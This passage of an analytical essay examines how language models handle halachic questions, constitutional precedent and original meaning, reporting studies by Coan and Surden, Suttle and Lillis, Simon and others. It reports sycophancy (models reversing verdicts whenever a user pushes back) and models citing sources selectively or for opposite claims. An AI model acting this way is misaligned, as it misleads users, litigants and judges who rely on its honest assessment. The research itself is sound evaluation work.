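### Brand's conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *The Intersection of Halacha and Artificial Intelligence*, Ezra Brand, who blogs about the Talmud, describes giving GPT-4 a question from the 2023 exam. Observant Jews salt meat to draw out its blood. The *Tur*, a fourteenth-century code, forbids using a vessel without holes after someone has salted meat in it, yet under an accepted rule, salting does not affect vessels. The task was to explain how the authorities reconciled the two. The question has the form of a Talmudic objection, and the answer should be a distinction.

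GPT-4 drew different distinctions on consecutive days. One was between a vessel that salts its contents and one that becomes forbidden, and the other was between vessels meant for salting and vessels that are not. Brand first wrote that the content seemed correct, but later in the same post admitted he lacked the background to judge it. He could not find official answers.

In 2025 he asked GPT-5, in its "Thinking" mode, the question for *The Robot Rabbi*. GPT-5 answered that dry salt does not affect a vessel, but that without holes the blood and juices collect at the bottom and act like hot liquid, which the vessel absorbs. This distinction is better than GPT-4's because it explains why the holes matter. However, nobody graded the answer, and GPT-5 credited the solution to "the authorities" without naming any. Its displayed reasoning also included views about earthenware and small amounts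 as other possible explanations, but the answer did not offer them as alternatives. This roughly fits the complaint in an opinion article in J. The Jewish News of Northern California that AI flattens Jewish debate into a single answer.

Brand also asked GPT-5 for a hiddush (a new insight from existing sources) about the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. GPT-5 proposed that in Jewish law a place can consist of shared intention and convention instead of physical space. A virtual room would count as a place if it had a stable location and its users treated it as bounded. Someone who always prayed at the same virtual coordinates would satisfy the preference for a fixed place of prayer, and privacy settings could serve as the partition that stops neighbours from looking into each other's courtyards.

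When Brand asked for sources, GPT-5 listed the Talmud on fixed places of prayer, the law of harm caused by looking, and the rule that commercial custom can make a purchase binding. Brand says he did not check any of the answers for invented material. GPT-5 first cited Kiddushin 26a for the rule that a courtyard can acquire property for its owner, but after looking up the page it corrected itself and cited it for acquiring land and the goods sold with it.

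Even if every citation is accurate, the sources support the idea only loosely. Custom can validate a purchase, but it doesn't follow that custom can create a place. One source, the *Mishnah Berurah*, counts against the idea because it uses a physical distance, treating anywhere within four cubits (about two metres) as the same place for prayer. By that measure, a man who logs in from his kitchen one day and his office the next is not in the same place, even though his virtual coordinates are the same. GPT-5 quoted this source in support without mentioning the problem. It might have answered with a distinction if Brand had raised the objection, but he asked only for sources and links.

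The hiddush is an attempt to extend Jewish law, since it leaves every existing ruling in place. Brand had published a GPT-4 conversation about Jewish law in the metaverse two years earlier, so the subject was not entirely new.

In *Follow-up on 'Contemporary Methods of Studying Talmud'*, Brand had guessed that models would be best suited to the Brisker method of Talmud study, which explains disputes through sharp conceptual distinctions. He thought academic scholarship would be harder to automate because it uses a wider range of tools, such as comparing manuscripts. GPT-5's response to him, however, was that academic work is easier to automate reliably because manuscripts provide something to check the results against, whereas a model doing Brisker analysis can produce elegant ideas with little support in the texts. A model's opinion of its own abilities is weak evidence, but GPT-5's metaverse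 argument is an example of an elegant idea with little textual support.

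## Models deciding constitutional cases on abortion and affirmative action

Rabbis and Muslim jurists rarely announce that they are overturning a settled ruling, and neither the prosbul nor Egypt's obligatory bequest was presented as doing so. But the United States Supreme Court has openly overruled its own decisions more than two hundred times, usually explaining why in a written opinion. A tester can therefore ask a model directly for an opinion overruling a precedent, a form American lawyers already know how to read.

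### Six forms of argument

In 1982 the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt sorted American constitutional arguments into six forms, and lawyers still use his list. Both sides of a hard case, such as one on abortion, can usually find arguments of each form. In Roe v. Wade (1973), the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), it kept that right before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, but let states regulate abortion if they did not impose an "undue burden".

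| Form | For the right | Against the right |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The Fourteenth Amendment protects "liberty" | No clause mentions abortion |
| History | Early common law was more lenient in the first months of pregnancy | Most states outlawed abortion in 1868, when the amendment took effect |
| Structure | Courts protect individuals from majorities | Elected legislatures should settle disputed moral questions |
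| Precedent | Roe and Casey | Later decisions weakened both |
| Consequences | People planned their lives around Roe | Lower courts could not apply "undue burden" consistently |
| National ethos | Americans value personal autonomy | The right has no deep roots in American tradition |

Originalists and living constitutionalists rank these forms differently. Most originalists look for a provision's original public meaning, which is what an informed reader would have understood when it was adopted. They rely first on text and history, and consider consequences or ethos, if at all, only when those don't settle the question. Originalists disagree about how long a mistaken precedent should stand. Living constitutionalists start from the same text but think its meaning can develop in light of precedent, consequences and present values.

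Reformers have won with both methods. In Lawrence v. Texas (2003), the Court struck down a ban on same-sex intimacy and overruled a decision only 17 years old, relying partly on a growing recognition that adults may run their own private lives. A year later, in Crawford v. Washington, Justice Scalia used the history of the right to confront witnesses to discard a 1980 rule that let prosecutors use an absent witness's statement if a judge found it reliable. Originalist reformers present a change as a return to an older meaning, much as the Babylonian rabbis did with the prosbul.

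### Coan and Surden's simulation

In 2024 two American law professors, Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two cases that the US Supreme Court had recently decided. In Dobbs (2022), the justices overruled Roe and Casey. In Students for Fair Admissions (2023), they effectively ended the use of race in university admissions, which Grutter v. Bollinger had allowed since 2003.

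In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden told each model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion beginning with a clear yes or no. The opinion had to reflect the law as of 1 June 2022, a few weeks before Dobbs. They tried four versions of the instructions in separate conversations. In one they named no method, in another they asked for the liberal living constitutionalism of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, and in a third they said only that the justice was committed to original public meaning.

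The last version described originalism at length. Under that description, the original meaning is often indeterminate, and it counts as determinate only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. When the meaning is indeterminate, the justice can consider precedent, institutional competence, constitutional structure, prudence and moral reasoning.

| Instructions | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? (Claude / GPT-4) | Should the Court overrule Grutter? (Claude / GPT-4) |
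|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Originalism, short | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Originalism, long | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

The two models agreed on every answer, but Coan and Surden contradict themselves about the last row. Their table shows both models overruling Grutter, while they write in their discussion that both models found the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and kept the precedents. If the table is right, the longer description of originalism led the models to keep Roe but still overrule Grutter.

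Coan and Surden think the models followed precedent by default because predicting text favours what is already established. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for the law as of June 2022, when Roe and Grutter still stood, so a model that upheld them may just have been following the instructions. Either way, the models that upheld these precedents were applying existing law, and the models attempted to revise it only when the instructions named a method that favoured revision.

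When asked to apply originalism, both models voted against affirmative action. This surprised the researchers, who report a "fairly strong academic consensus" that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They suggest that the models had picked up a correlation between originalism and conservative politics. The models may also have been repeating a published opinion. Claude 3 Opus's training data ran to August 2023, after Justice Thomas wrote a long originalist attack on affirmative action in Students for Fair Admissions. The simulation therefore can't show that either model worked out an originalist argument for itself.

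### Sixteen reversals

Coan and Surden then gave each model standard counterarguments to each of its answers. When GPT-4 defended the right to abortion as a living constitutionalist, for example, they asked it to consider nearly every argument in the right-hand column of the table above. They added that anyone who had relied on Roe could simply change their approach to sex and contraception. Each model reversed itself in all eight cases.

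Coan and Surden read this as sycophancy and call it the main red flag in their results. An interpreter that always agrees with the last person to speak is useless as a judge, but a good judge must be able to change her mind when she hears serious arguments, as these were. Unlike the false premises in *IslamicLegalBench*, they were disputed rather than simply wrong, so a competent judge could have accepted or rejected them. Five of the nine justices in Dobbs accepted most of them. Perhaps the models were open to argument, or perhaps the questions are so closely balanced that any good argument can change the answer.

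These explanations predict different results in experiments that Coan and Surden did not run:

| Experiment | Sycophancy | Openness to argument | Closely balanced question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask many times without counterarguments | Same answer each time | Same answer each time | Answers probably split |
| Offer bad counterarguments | Model reverses | Model keeps its answer | Bad arguments make little difference |
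| Offer good counterarguments in a new conversation, without the model's earlier answer | Model changes sides less often | Model changes sides about as often | Model changes sides about as often |

Another possible explanation is the wording of the request. After listing the counterarguments, Coan and Surden told the model to "rewrite your decision", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to reach a different result. Asking the model to "decide whether these arguments change your answer" would have been a fairer test.

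The reversals under living constitutionalism are the hardest to defend as openness to argument. A justice in Brennan's tradition already knows that states outlawed abortion in 1868 and doesn't think this fact decides the case. To reverse, such a justice would have to rely on the other counterarguments, such as the confusion in the lower courts, or abandon the method. The opinions might show which the models did, but Coan and Surden report only the verdicts.

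### Moving judgment into the prompt

Since Jeremy Bentham, some legal thinkers have hoped for law so precise that judges could apply it without using their own values. Coan and Surden argue that models will not deliver this, because of what they call the "law of conservation of judgment". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hard constitutional cases require a choice between methods, and usually further choices within a method.
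2. If the user names a method, the user has made that choice in the prompt.
3. If the user names none, the model's training and the wording of the question settle the choice, and the user may not notice.
4. Letting a model decide is itself a choice that somebody has to justify.

The simulation supports the second step well. A single sentence about originalism changed both models' answers on both questions. The longer version also shows how much a user can hide in a prompt. The 75% threshold comes from the originalist scholar Lawrence Solum, but he suggested only that the right figure lies between 60% and 90%, so Coan and Surden had to choose a number within that range.

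For the third step, they asked two models whether the Third Amendment would keep the governor of Colorado out of someone's home. The amendment stops the government from quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. GPT-4o said it would not keep the governor out, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude 3 Opus said it would, arguing that the amendment covers any agent of the government.

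In a shorter article, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), Coan and Surden say that neither answer was wrong in any straightforward sense, since one model read the text literally and the other looked to its purpose. This is too lenient on Claude's answer, which relied partly on the mistaken claim that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government". A federal appeals court extended it to the National Guard in 1982, but a federal judge in Nevada held in 2015 that police officers are not soldiers under the amendment. A better-informed model could avoid this mistake about precedent without making any value judgment.

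A formalist could accept all four steps and still want a model to decide cases. Suppose a court published one prompt and used it with one model in every case. Someone would still have to exercise judgment in writing the prompt, but they would do so in public, before knowing which litigants it would help. Many people who want judges to follow rules want this. Coan and Surden leave room for it, since they say judgment can be moved or concentrated and accept that models might help decide easy cases. The scheme would fail, however, if the result also depended on who wrote the better brief or whose brief came first.

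### Fifteen split decisions and twenty judges

Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar, and David Lillis, a computer scientist, measured both of these effects in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026 and later expanded. They used 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose the cases for their difficulty, not because they were constitutional.

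GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side. In each trial, a judge model received the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

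The advocates appeared on either side at random. A judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should therefore have let each advocate win about half the time. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

A judge that sides with the same advocate 75% of the time scores 0.25, and one that always does so scores 0.5.

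Average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairs, they won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The highest rate came from DeepSeek's chat model. In a real court, a rate that high would mean the choice of lawyer mattered more than the merits of the case.

A judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones also gets a low score, so a low score isn't necessarily good. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, had the lowest average score. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its decision 58% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11% of its decisions. Some or all of those changes may be random, since it also departed from its usual answer in about a tenth of runs with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning departed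 from its usual answer in only 3% of such runs, but swapping the order changed 18% of its decisions. The order of the briefs has no legal significance, so this sensitivity to order is a problem for a court that wants to fix its prompt in advance.

### Changing sides under pressure

Suttle and Lillis also ran an experiment very close to the last one in the table of predictions. They first asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. The judge saw this argument either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its earlier answer. The table gives the share of trials in which the judge changed sides, with each model at its higher reasoning setting.

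| Judge | Fresh prompt (%) | After its own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek (reasoning model) | 74 | 46 |

Claude Sonnet was five times as likely to change sides in the version where a user seemed to be disagreeing with it. If the argument itself had convinced it, it should have changed sides about equally often in both versions. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, which is the most natural reading. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite pattern, usually accepting a one-sided argument but doing so less often when it had already given its own answer.

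Coan and Surden's procedure resembles the one used for the right-hand column, so these results make sycophancy a more likely explanation for Claude 3 Opus's reversals, although this is an inference from newer models in the same family. The results for GPT-5.1 give no similar reason to suspect GPT-4 of sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini kept their answers in about nine cases out of ten, which shows that models don't always give way. Those disputes were less famous than abortion, however, and the models may have treated them differently.

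This experiment included no bad arguments, so it can't show whether the models that changed sides were responding to the quality of the arguments. Another of Suttle and Lillis's tests gives a little evidence that legal content matters. They had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself and gave one of the two a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with success rates from 51% to 68%, though only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

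They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same party and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The experts who checked the grades for *IslamicLegalBench* agreed much more often, but they had a reference answer to compare with. Even trained readers may not agree on which argument for reform is better when they have no reference answer.

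### Legal philosophy against memory

A model that follows an interpretive method should be able to follow it to a conclusion the Supreme Court rejected. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something like this on ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked the models how a particular justice would answer the main legal question in 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent.

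The models received a profile of each justice instead of a name. The profile drew on the justice's earlier opinions to place him or her on 14 scales, such as originalism against living constitutionalism and text against purpose. Each case appeared once with the author of the majority opinion and once with the author of the dissent. Without a profile, a model could not tell the two apart, so its overall accuracy had to be 50%.

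| | Majority author (%) | Dissenter (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| With a profile | 82.9 | 40.6 | 61.7 |

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer about 91% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall, because always choosing the more common answer would have matched the Court in only 57% of cases. The profiles helped, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71% overall. But even with a dissenter's profile, the models gave the majority's answer about 59% of the time on average, often relying more on their memory of the result than on the philosophy they were given.

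It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from legal philosophy. One of the scales measures American conservatism against liberalism. Leaving it out reduced the gain only slightly, from 11.9 points to 10.1, in the version of the test that gave more weight to recent opinions. But other scales are political too. A justice who thinks the law should not distinguish between groups will probably vote against affirmative action, and a model can guess this without understanding how originalists argue.

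Zheng and colleagues suggest that future tests use unfamiliar cases and invented profiles. An invented profile could combine strict originalism with liberal politics, so that a model relying on the usual association would get the answer wrong.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,749 cases to place 32 models on the same ideological scale as 15 justices. The models cluster more closely than the justices do, and most agree about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees. This balance could reflect memorization rather than neutrality, because many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so, and a model that has memorized those results will agree with both groups.

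### Grading the opinions

All of these experiments count verdicts, so someone would have to read a model's opinions and judge the reasoning to find out whether it can argue for revision.

Recognising a form of argument is the easier part of reasoning within a tradition's methods. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) asked four models to label the kinds of interpretation in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Their average scores ranged from 70 to 79 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. They were usually best at spotting arguments from wording and worst at spotting arguments from the legal system as a whole. A model at that level could help sort many opinions, but it would mislabel too many sentences to check a single opinion reliably.

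Suttle and Lillis had similar trouble when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify their advocates' arguments. It matched the human-checked label for the main argument in only half of a 50-item sample. With those labels, arguments that relied mainly on the text won more often than arguments that relied mainly on purpose. This may be weak evidence of what persuades models, since advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them.

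Judging quality is harder still. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. When GPT-4o graded the models' written work, it gave higher marks than the human examiners did and hardly distinguished the better papers from the much worse ones. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had found. The exam is not about constitutional law, and GPT-4o is an old model, but a grader of reform arguments would also need to catch bad arguments in polished opinions.

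### A brief for either side

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would uphold or overrule Roe, depending on the instructions. This makes them useful to advocates. A reformer, for example, can prepare for a debate by asking a model for the best originalist case against a precedent and then for the best reply.

It is a mistake to go on and ask the model whether the brief is right and count its agreement as support. Agreement is evidence only if a model agrees with sound arguments more often than with unsound ones:

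P(agrees | sound) / P(agrees | unsound) > 1.

A model that accepts every argument has a ratio of 1, so its agreement should not change anyone's mind. In Coan and Surden's simulation, the models accepted counterarguments whether they had upheld or overruled Roe. Agreement from a model that usually keeps its position, such as GPT-5.1, could be more informative, but only if better arguments are the ones that persuade it, which Suttle and Lillis did not test.

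A reformer also has to know which argument to request from a model. Since 2023, a supporter of affirmative action who wants to persuade originalists has needed an originalist argument for it. One such argument is that the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment also passed laws to help people freed from slavery, which suggests that its members did not think equal protection ruled out such measures. This is an internal argument for reform because it starts from premises that originalists accept, and a leading originalist, Justice Thomas, has had to answer it. He replied that "freedmen" was a formally race-neutral category. A current model could probably write the argument well on request, since law professors have been making it for decades. But when Coan and Surden asked two models to decide as originalists, without telling them which side to take, both voted to end affirmative action.

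## Models as readers of original constitutional meaning

An originalist vote to overrule a precedent depends on several judgments about history, precedent and method, including what the words of a provision meant to readers when it became law. Historians can check that judgment separately from the verdict. Article IV of the Constitution, for example, promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence". In 1787 the phrase meant riots and insurrections within a state, but someone who knew only today's English would take it to mean abuse in the home. Models learn mostly from recent text, so they could make the same kind of mistake.

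### Counting uses in old texts

Some originalists look for old meanings with corpus linguistics, the study of word use in large collections of texts (corpora). *Statistically Significant Judging* (Simon 2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher chooses a corpus, decides which meanings to count, and trains a team to sort the examples by meaning. The team looks at the neighbouring words, since "tide" means something different after "high" than after "roll". Ideally, team members work without seeing each other's decisions.

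The counts can mislead. In 2011, Justice Thomas Lee of the Utah Supreme Court looked at 500 random sentences containing "custody" and found that only 12 mentioned adoption. He used this to argue that a statute about custody decisions covered divorce but not adoption. But people may simply write about divorce more often, and that wouldn't show that the word "custody" excludes decisions made in an adoption.

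Most researchers use the Corpus of Founding Era American English (COFEA) for the late eighteenth century. Card (2025), in *Meaning Variation and Data Quality*, found that scanning errors turned "shall" into "thall" and "justice" into "juflice", so a keyword search misses many examples. A large share of the text also comes from a few famous founders.

Originalists disagree about whose understanding of the Constitution counts. Lawrence Solum looks for the meaning that ordinary citizens would have given the words. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (Rappaport and McGinnis 2024) argues that public meaning can include technical legal meanings. The two camps could search different texts and get different answers.

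Card also measured how much the Constitution's vocabulary has shifted in meaning. He used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. He hid a term in thousands of sentences, collected BERT's ten most likely replacements for each sentence, and compared the replacements from founding-era sentences with those from modern ones. A score of 0 means the two sets of replacements match exactly, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

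| Term | Typical founding-era replacements | Typical modern replacements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| domestic violence | invasion, insurrection | abuse, rape | 0.91 |
| capitation | direct, poll | medicare, payment | 0.90 |
| quartered | stationed, posted | sliced, chopped | 0.86 |

Constitutional terms had an average score of 0.62 between the two periods and 0.45 between legal and popular texts of the founding era. Card then looked at the 40 words that differed most between legal and popular texts. In the Constitution itself, 26 of them leaned towards the legal meaning and 12 were unclear. Scanning errors caused the other two to lean towards the popular meaning. Card calls this weak evidence that the Constitution's language is broadly legal.

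BERT learned from modern text, yet it recovered the old sense of "domestic violence" because Card gave it sentences from the period. A chatbot that answers without such sentences must rely on what it learned in training. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman 2023), which argues for using models to read contracts, concedes that models are unlikely to read a term as people did in a particular period.

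A current model would probably still interpret "domestic violence" correctly by drawing on commentaries on the Constitution, but its answer would add no new evidence about the eighteenth century. A model is most likely to give a modern reading to words that no commentator has discussed, which are the words a reformer would most need help with.

### Simon's experiment with "religion"

Simon compared chatbots with the legal scholar Lee Strang's 2017 corpus study of the word "religion" in the First Amendment. Over three years, Strang's team sorted uses of the word in COFEA and the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, a newspaper of the period. He concluded that the word's conventional meaning involved belief in a god.

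Simon asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether he was right, without mentioning him, and then narrowed the sources they could consider.

| Request | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the original conventional meaning theistic? | Not strictly | Primarily, but not exclusively | Not necessarily |
| Answer yes or no | No | No | No |
| Use only sources that existed at ratification | Not strictly | Declined to say | Primarily theistic |
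| Use only sources from that time that an originalist would consider | Probably theistic | Declined to say | More strongly theistic |

Simon emphasises that more specific instructions led ChatGPT to agree with Strang. She says Claude and Gemini hedged too much to be useful, which is a little unfair to Gemini, whose last answer also agreed with him. Claude's first answer, before it was asked for a yes or no, was also close to his view.

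The change in ChatGPT's answer is less reassuring than it looks. Its first answer relied partly on Supreme Court cases from 1947 and 1961, which are weak evidence of what readers thought in 1791. Limiting it to sources from the period should have fixed this, but its conclusion changed only when Simon mentioned originalists. The word may have led it to weigh the sources differently, or it may have associated originalists with a narrow reading of "religion", much as Coan and Surden suspected that their models associated originalism with conservative politics.

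ChatGPT's use of sources supports the second explanation. It cited James Madison's *Memorial and Remonstrance* of 1785 as a clear sign that religious freedom covered more than belief in a deity. In its next answer, it cited the same document to show that Madison did not have this broader meaning in mind. It did not quote the most relevant line in either answer, which describes religion as "the duty which we owe to our Creator". It also listed Jews and Quakers among "non-theistic groups".

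Simon then asked ChatGPT whether an originalist might think that "religion" was *not* theistic, and it replied that this was "absolutely possible". She concludes that a litigant can keep asking until the model supports the side he wants.

The experiment is weak evidence of whether a model can do corpus linguistics, since none of the three chatbots counted anything. Strang's team sorted examples of a word, while the chatbots mostly recalled famous documents and later opinions about them. Simon suggests that a judge could ask a model how often people used "religion" to refer to theism in 1789. Unless the model can search a corpus, any figure it gives will be a guess. She doesn't name the model versions, and the chatbots may have been trained on Strang's article, which had been in print for years.

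Simon is undecided on whether judges may legitimately use models this way. She thinks models are promising in theory because they are fast and cheap, and a judge can publish the whole exchange. A judge who suspects a party has manipulated the results can ask the model herself, whereas she could never repeat three years of sorting. On the other hand, even the engineers who build models can't fully explain the models' answers, and a chatbot's reply may only make an originalist opinion look more empirical than it is. Simon leaves the choice to each judge. Her argument about checking is the weakest part of her case, because her own experiment shows that a judge who words the question differently may get a different answer.

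### Unstable answers about present-day words

Most research on whether models can reliably interpret legal words is about what those words ordinarily mean today. Much of it responds to Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who in 2024 asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked each question in nine ways, for instance by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. They also had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute.

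Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plainest wording. Across the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. GPT-4, the strongest model, did so on only five disputes, but on 125 of the 138 it gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered.

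GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the best wording and a cut-off the researchers fitted to the human data, it predicted the majority's view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

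Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in one case out of six makes a tool unsuitable for judges. It might be fairer to compare the tool with a single judge, whose intuition would also sometimes differ from the majority's. The researchers deliberately chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond text prediction and basic instruction-following, so the results may not hold for current systems.

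Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, ran a larger experiment on commercial products. According to Harvard Law School, she asked 16 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 "historical textualist interpretation questions", in more than 800,000 queries. (Textualists interpret a law by the ordinary meaning of its words when it was written.) The answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable.

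The Harvard account doesn't say how often answers changed, so the seriousness of the problem is hard to judge. "Historical" may also just mean that the questions came from old disputes, such as the 1893 case in which the Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for customs purposes. The account's two examples are whether a tomato is a vegetable and whether a car is a vehicle, and neither involves a word whose meaning has obviously changed.

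In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave models 500 questions drawn from real cases and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed sides when asked the same question again, even at the setting that minimises randomness. The questions concerned whole disputes rather than the meaning of a word.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, re-examined experiments, mainly on contracts and statutes, that supporters of using models for legal interpretation had offered as evidence. They report that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often altered the results, sometimes enough to change who would win. They compare this to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot.

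They call this the reliability gap and distinguish it from an epistemic gap, which is that even a stable method may measure the wrong thing. The epistemic gap is the more serious problem for originalists, because a model that always gave the same answer about "religion" could be reliably reporting how people use the word now.

### One source among several

Newsom wants to use models alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. He has said that judges should not ask ChatGPT to decide the question before them, although he did put the trampoline question to it in 2024. He thinks models can indicate how ordinary people use words because their training text runs from novels to gossip and comment threads. Arbel and Hoffman add that a judge's own sense of language is also shaped by the judge's time. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers intuition to a model, but not to someone who prefers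 a corpus.

Newsom's former clerk, Alana Frederick, argues that prediction is the right tool if a model learns from experiments on how people understand language. But nobody can run such experiments on readers from 1791.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes that there is one. Purushothama and colleagues add that models probably draw more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. If so, a judge who consults a dictionary and then a model may be relying on much the same evidence twice.

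The same problem limits Chen's suggestion that agreement among many models, across many prompts, might show that a meaning is clear. Models from different companies may agree about what "religion" meant in 1791 because they were trained on the same scholarship.

### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep modern meanings out is to train a model without modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting current models to write like people from the past did not give convincing results. Further training on about 200 period passages brought a commercial model's style much closer to that of the period, but the model retained its modern knowledge. The researchers think only training from scratch on period text is sure to avoid anachronism.

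Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. They checked its cutoff with descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it gave lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913. Talkie, a larger model, was trained on text published before 1931. *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (Boing Boing, 2026) reports that this text included case law. But later information can enter the training data through misdated documents and modern notes. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936.

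These models are also much weaker than current ones. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, though some of the questions may assume modern knowledge. A model this weak might reproduce how people used a word without being able to argue from that usage.

Their dates don't suit the founding era either. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so its use of "religion" would reflect Victorian usage more than that of 1791. It might do better with the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, although its training text continues for another 45 years. Nobody appears to have published a test of any such model on the meaning of legal terms. Card's list of words whose meanings have changed would be an easy starting point for one.

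### An argument without its historical premise

Suppose a reformer asks a model for an originalist brief that the Supreme Court should stop treating non-theistic beliefs as religion. The argument might go:

1. In 1791, readers understood "religion" in the First Amendment to mean belief in a god and the duties that follow from it.
2. The original meaning binds courts today.
3. Decisions that protect non-theistic beliefs as religion depart from that meaning.
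4. The Court should therefore overrule them.

Originalists already accept the second step, but they accept the first only if evidence from the period supports it. In Simon's experiment, ChatGPT produced outputs both denying and asserting a claim close to the first step. If the model's output is the only support for that step, the brief is not yet an internal argument for reform, and an originalist judge can dismiss it without considering the rest of the argument.

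The model could repair this by quoting Madison's line about "the duty which we owe to our Creator". Anyone can check the quotation, and opponents would have to answer it whether a historian or a machine had found it. They could reasonably reply that nearly everyone who wrote about religion in America in 1791 believed in a god, so most uses of the word would be theistic even if it had a wider meaning. Justice Lee's argument about "custody" has the same weakness.

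*The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, by the legal scholar Richard Fallon, makes a broader objection. Some provisions of the Constitution are clear, such as the one giving each state "two Senators", but members of the founding generation often disagreed about what others meant. In those cases, Fallon argues, facts about language and history can rarely settle a modern dispute. Even a model that read every word as its first readers did would have to argue for one side where those readers disagreed.

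## Casuistry and reasoning from settled cases

When the words of a rule leave a question open, lawyers often ask which earlier case the new one most resembles. Catholic theologians once dealt with questions of conscience in much the same way, largely to help priests who heard confessions. Their method, casuistry, peaked between about 1550 and 1650, and its name later came to mean making clever excuses. Its best-known modern defence is *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), by the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

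Jonsen and Toulmin had both worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s. They noticed that its members usually agreed about particular experiments but gave conflicting reasons for their judgments. The two men concluded that moral knowledge rests more on clear cases than on theories.

### How a casuist argues

A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody in the tradition doubts the answer. For example, a man may kill an attacker who is about to kill him, if he has no other way to save his life. The casuist then changes the circumstances one at a time. Perhaps the man could run away, or the attacker only wants his purse, or the other man has insulted him but not attacked him. The answer becomes less certain as the case moves further from the paradigm.

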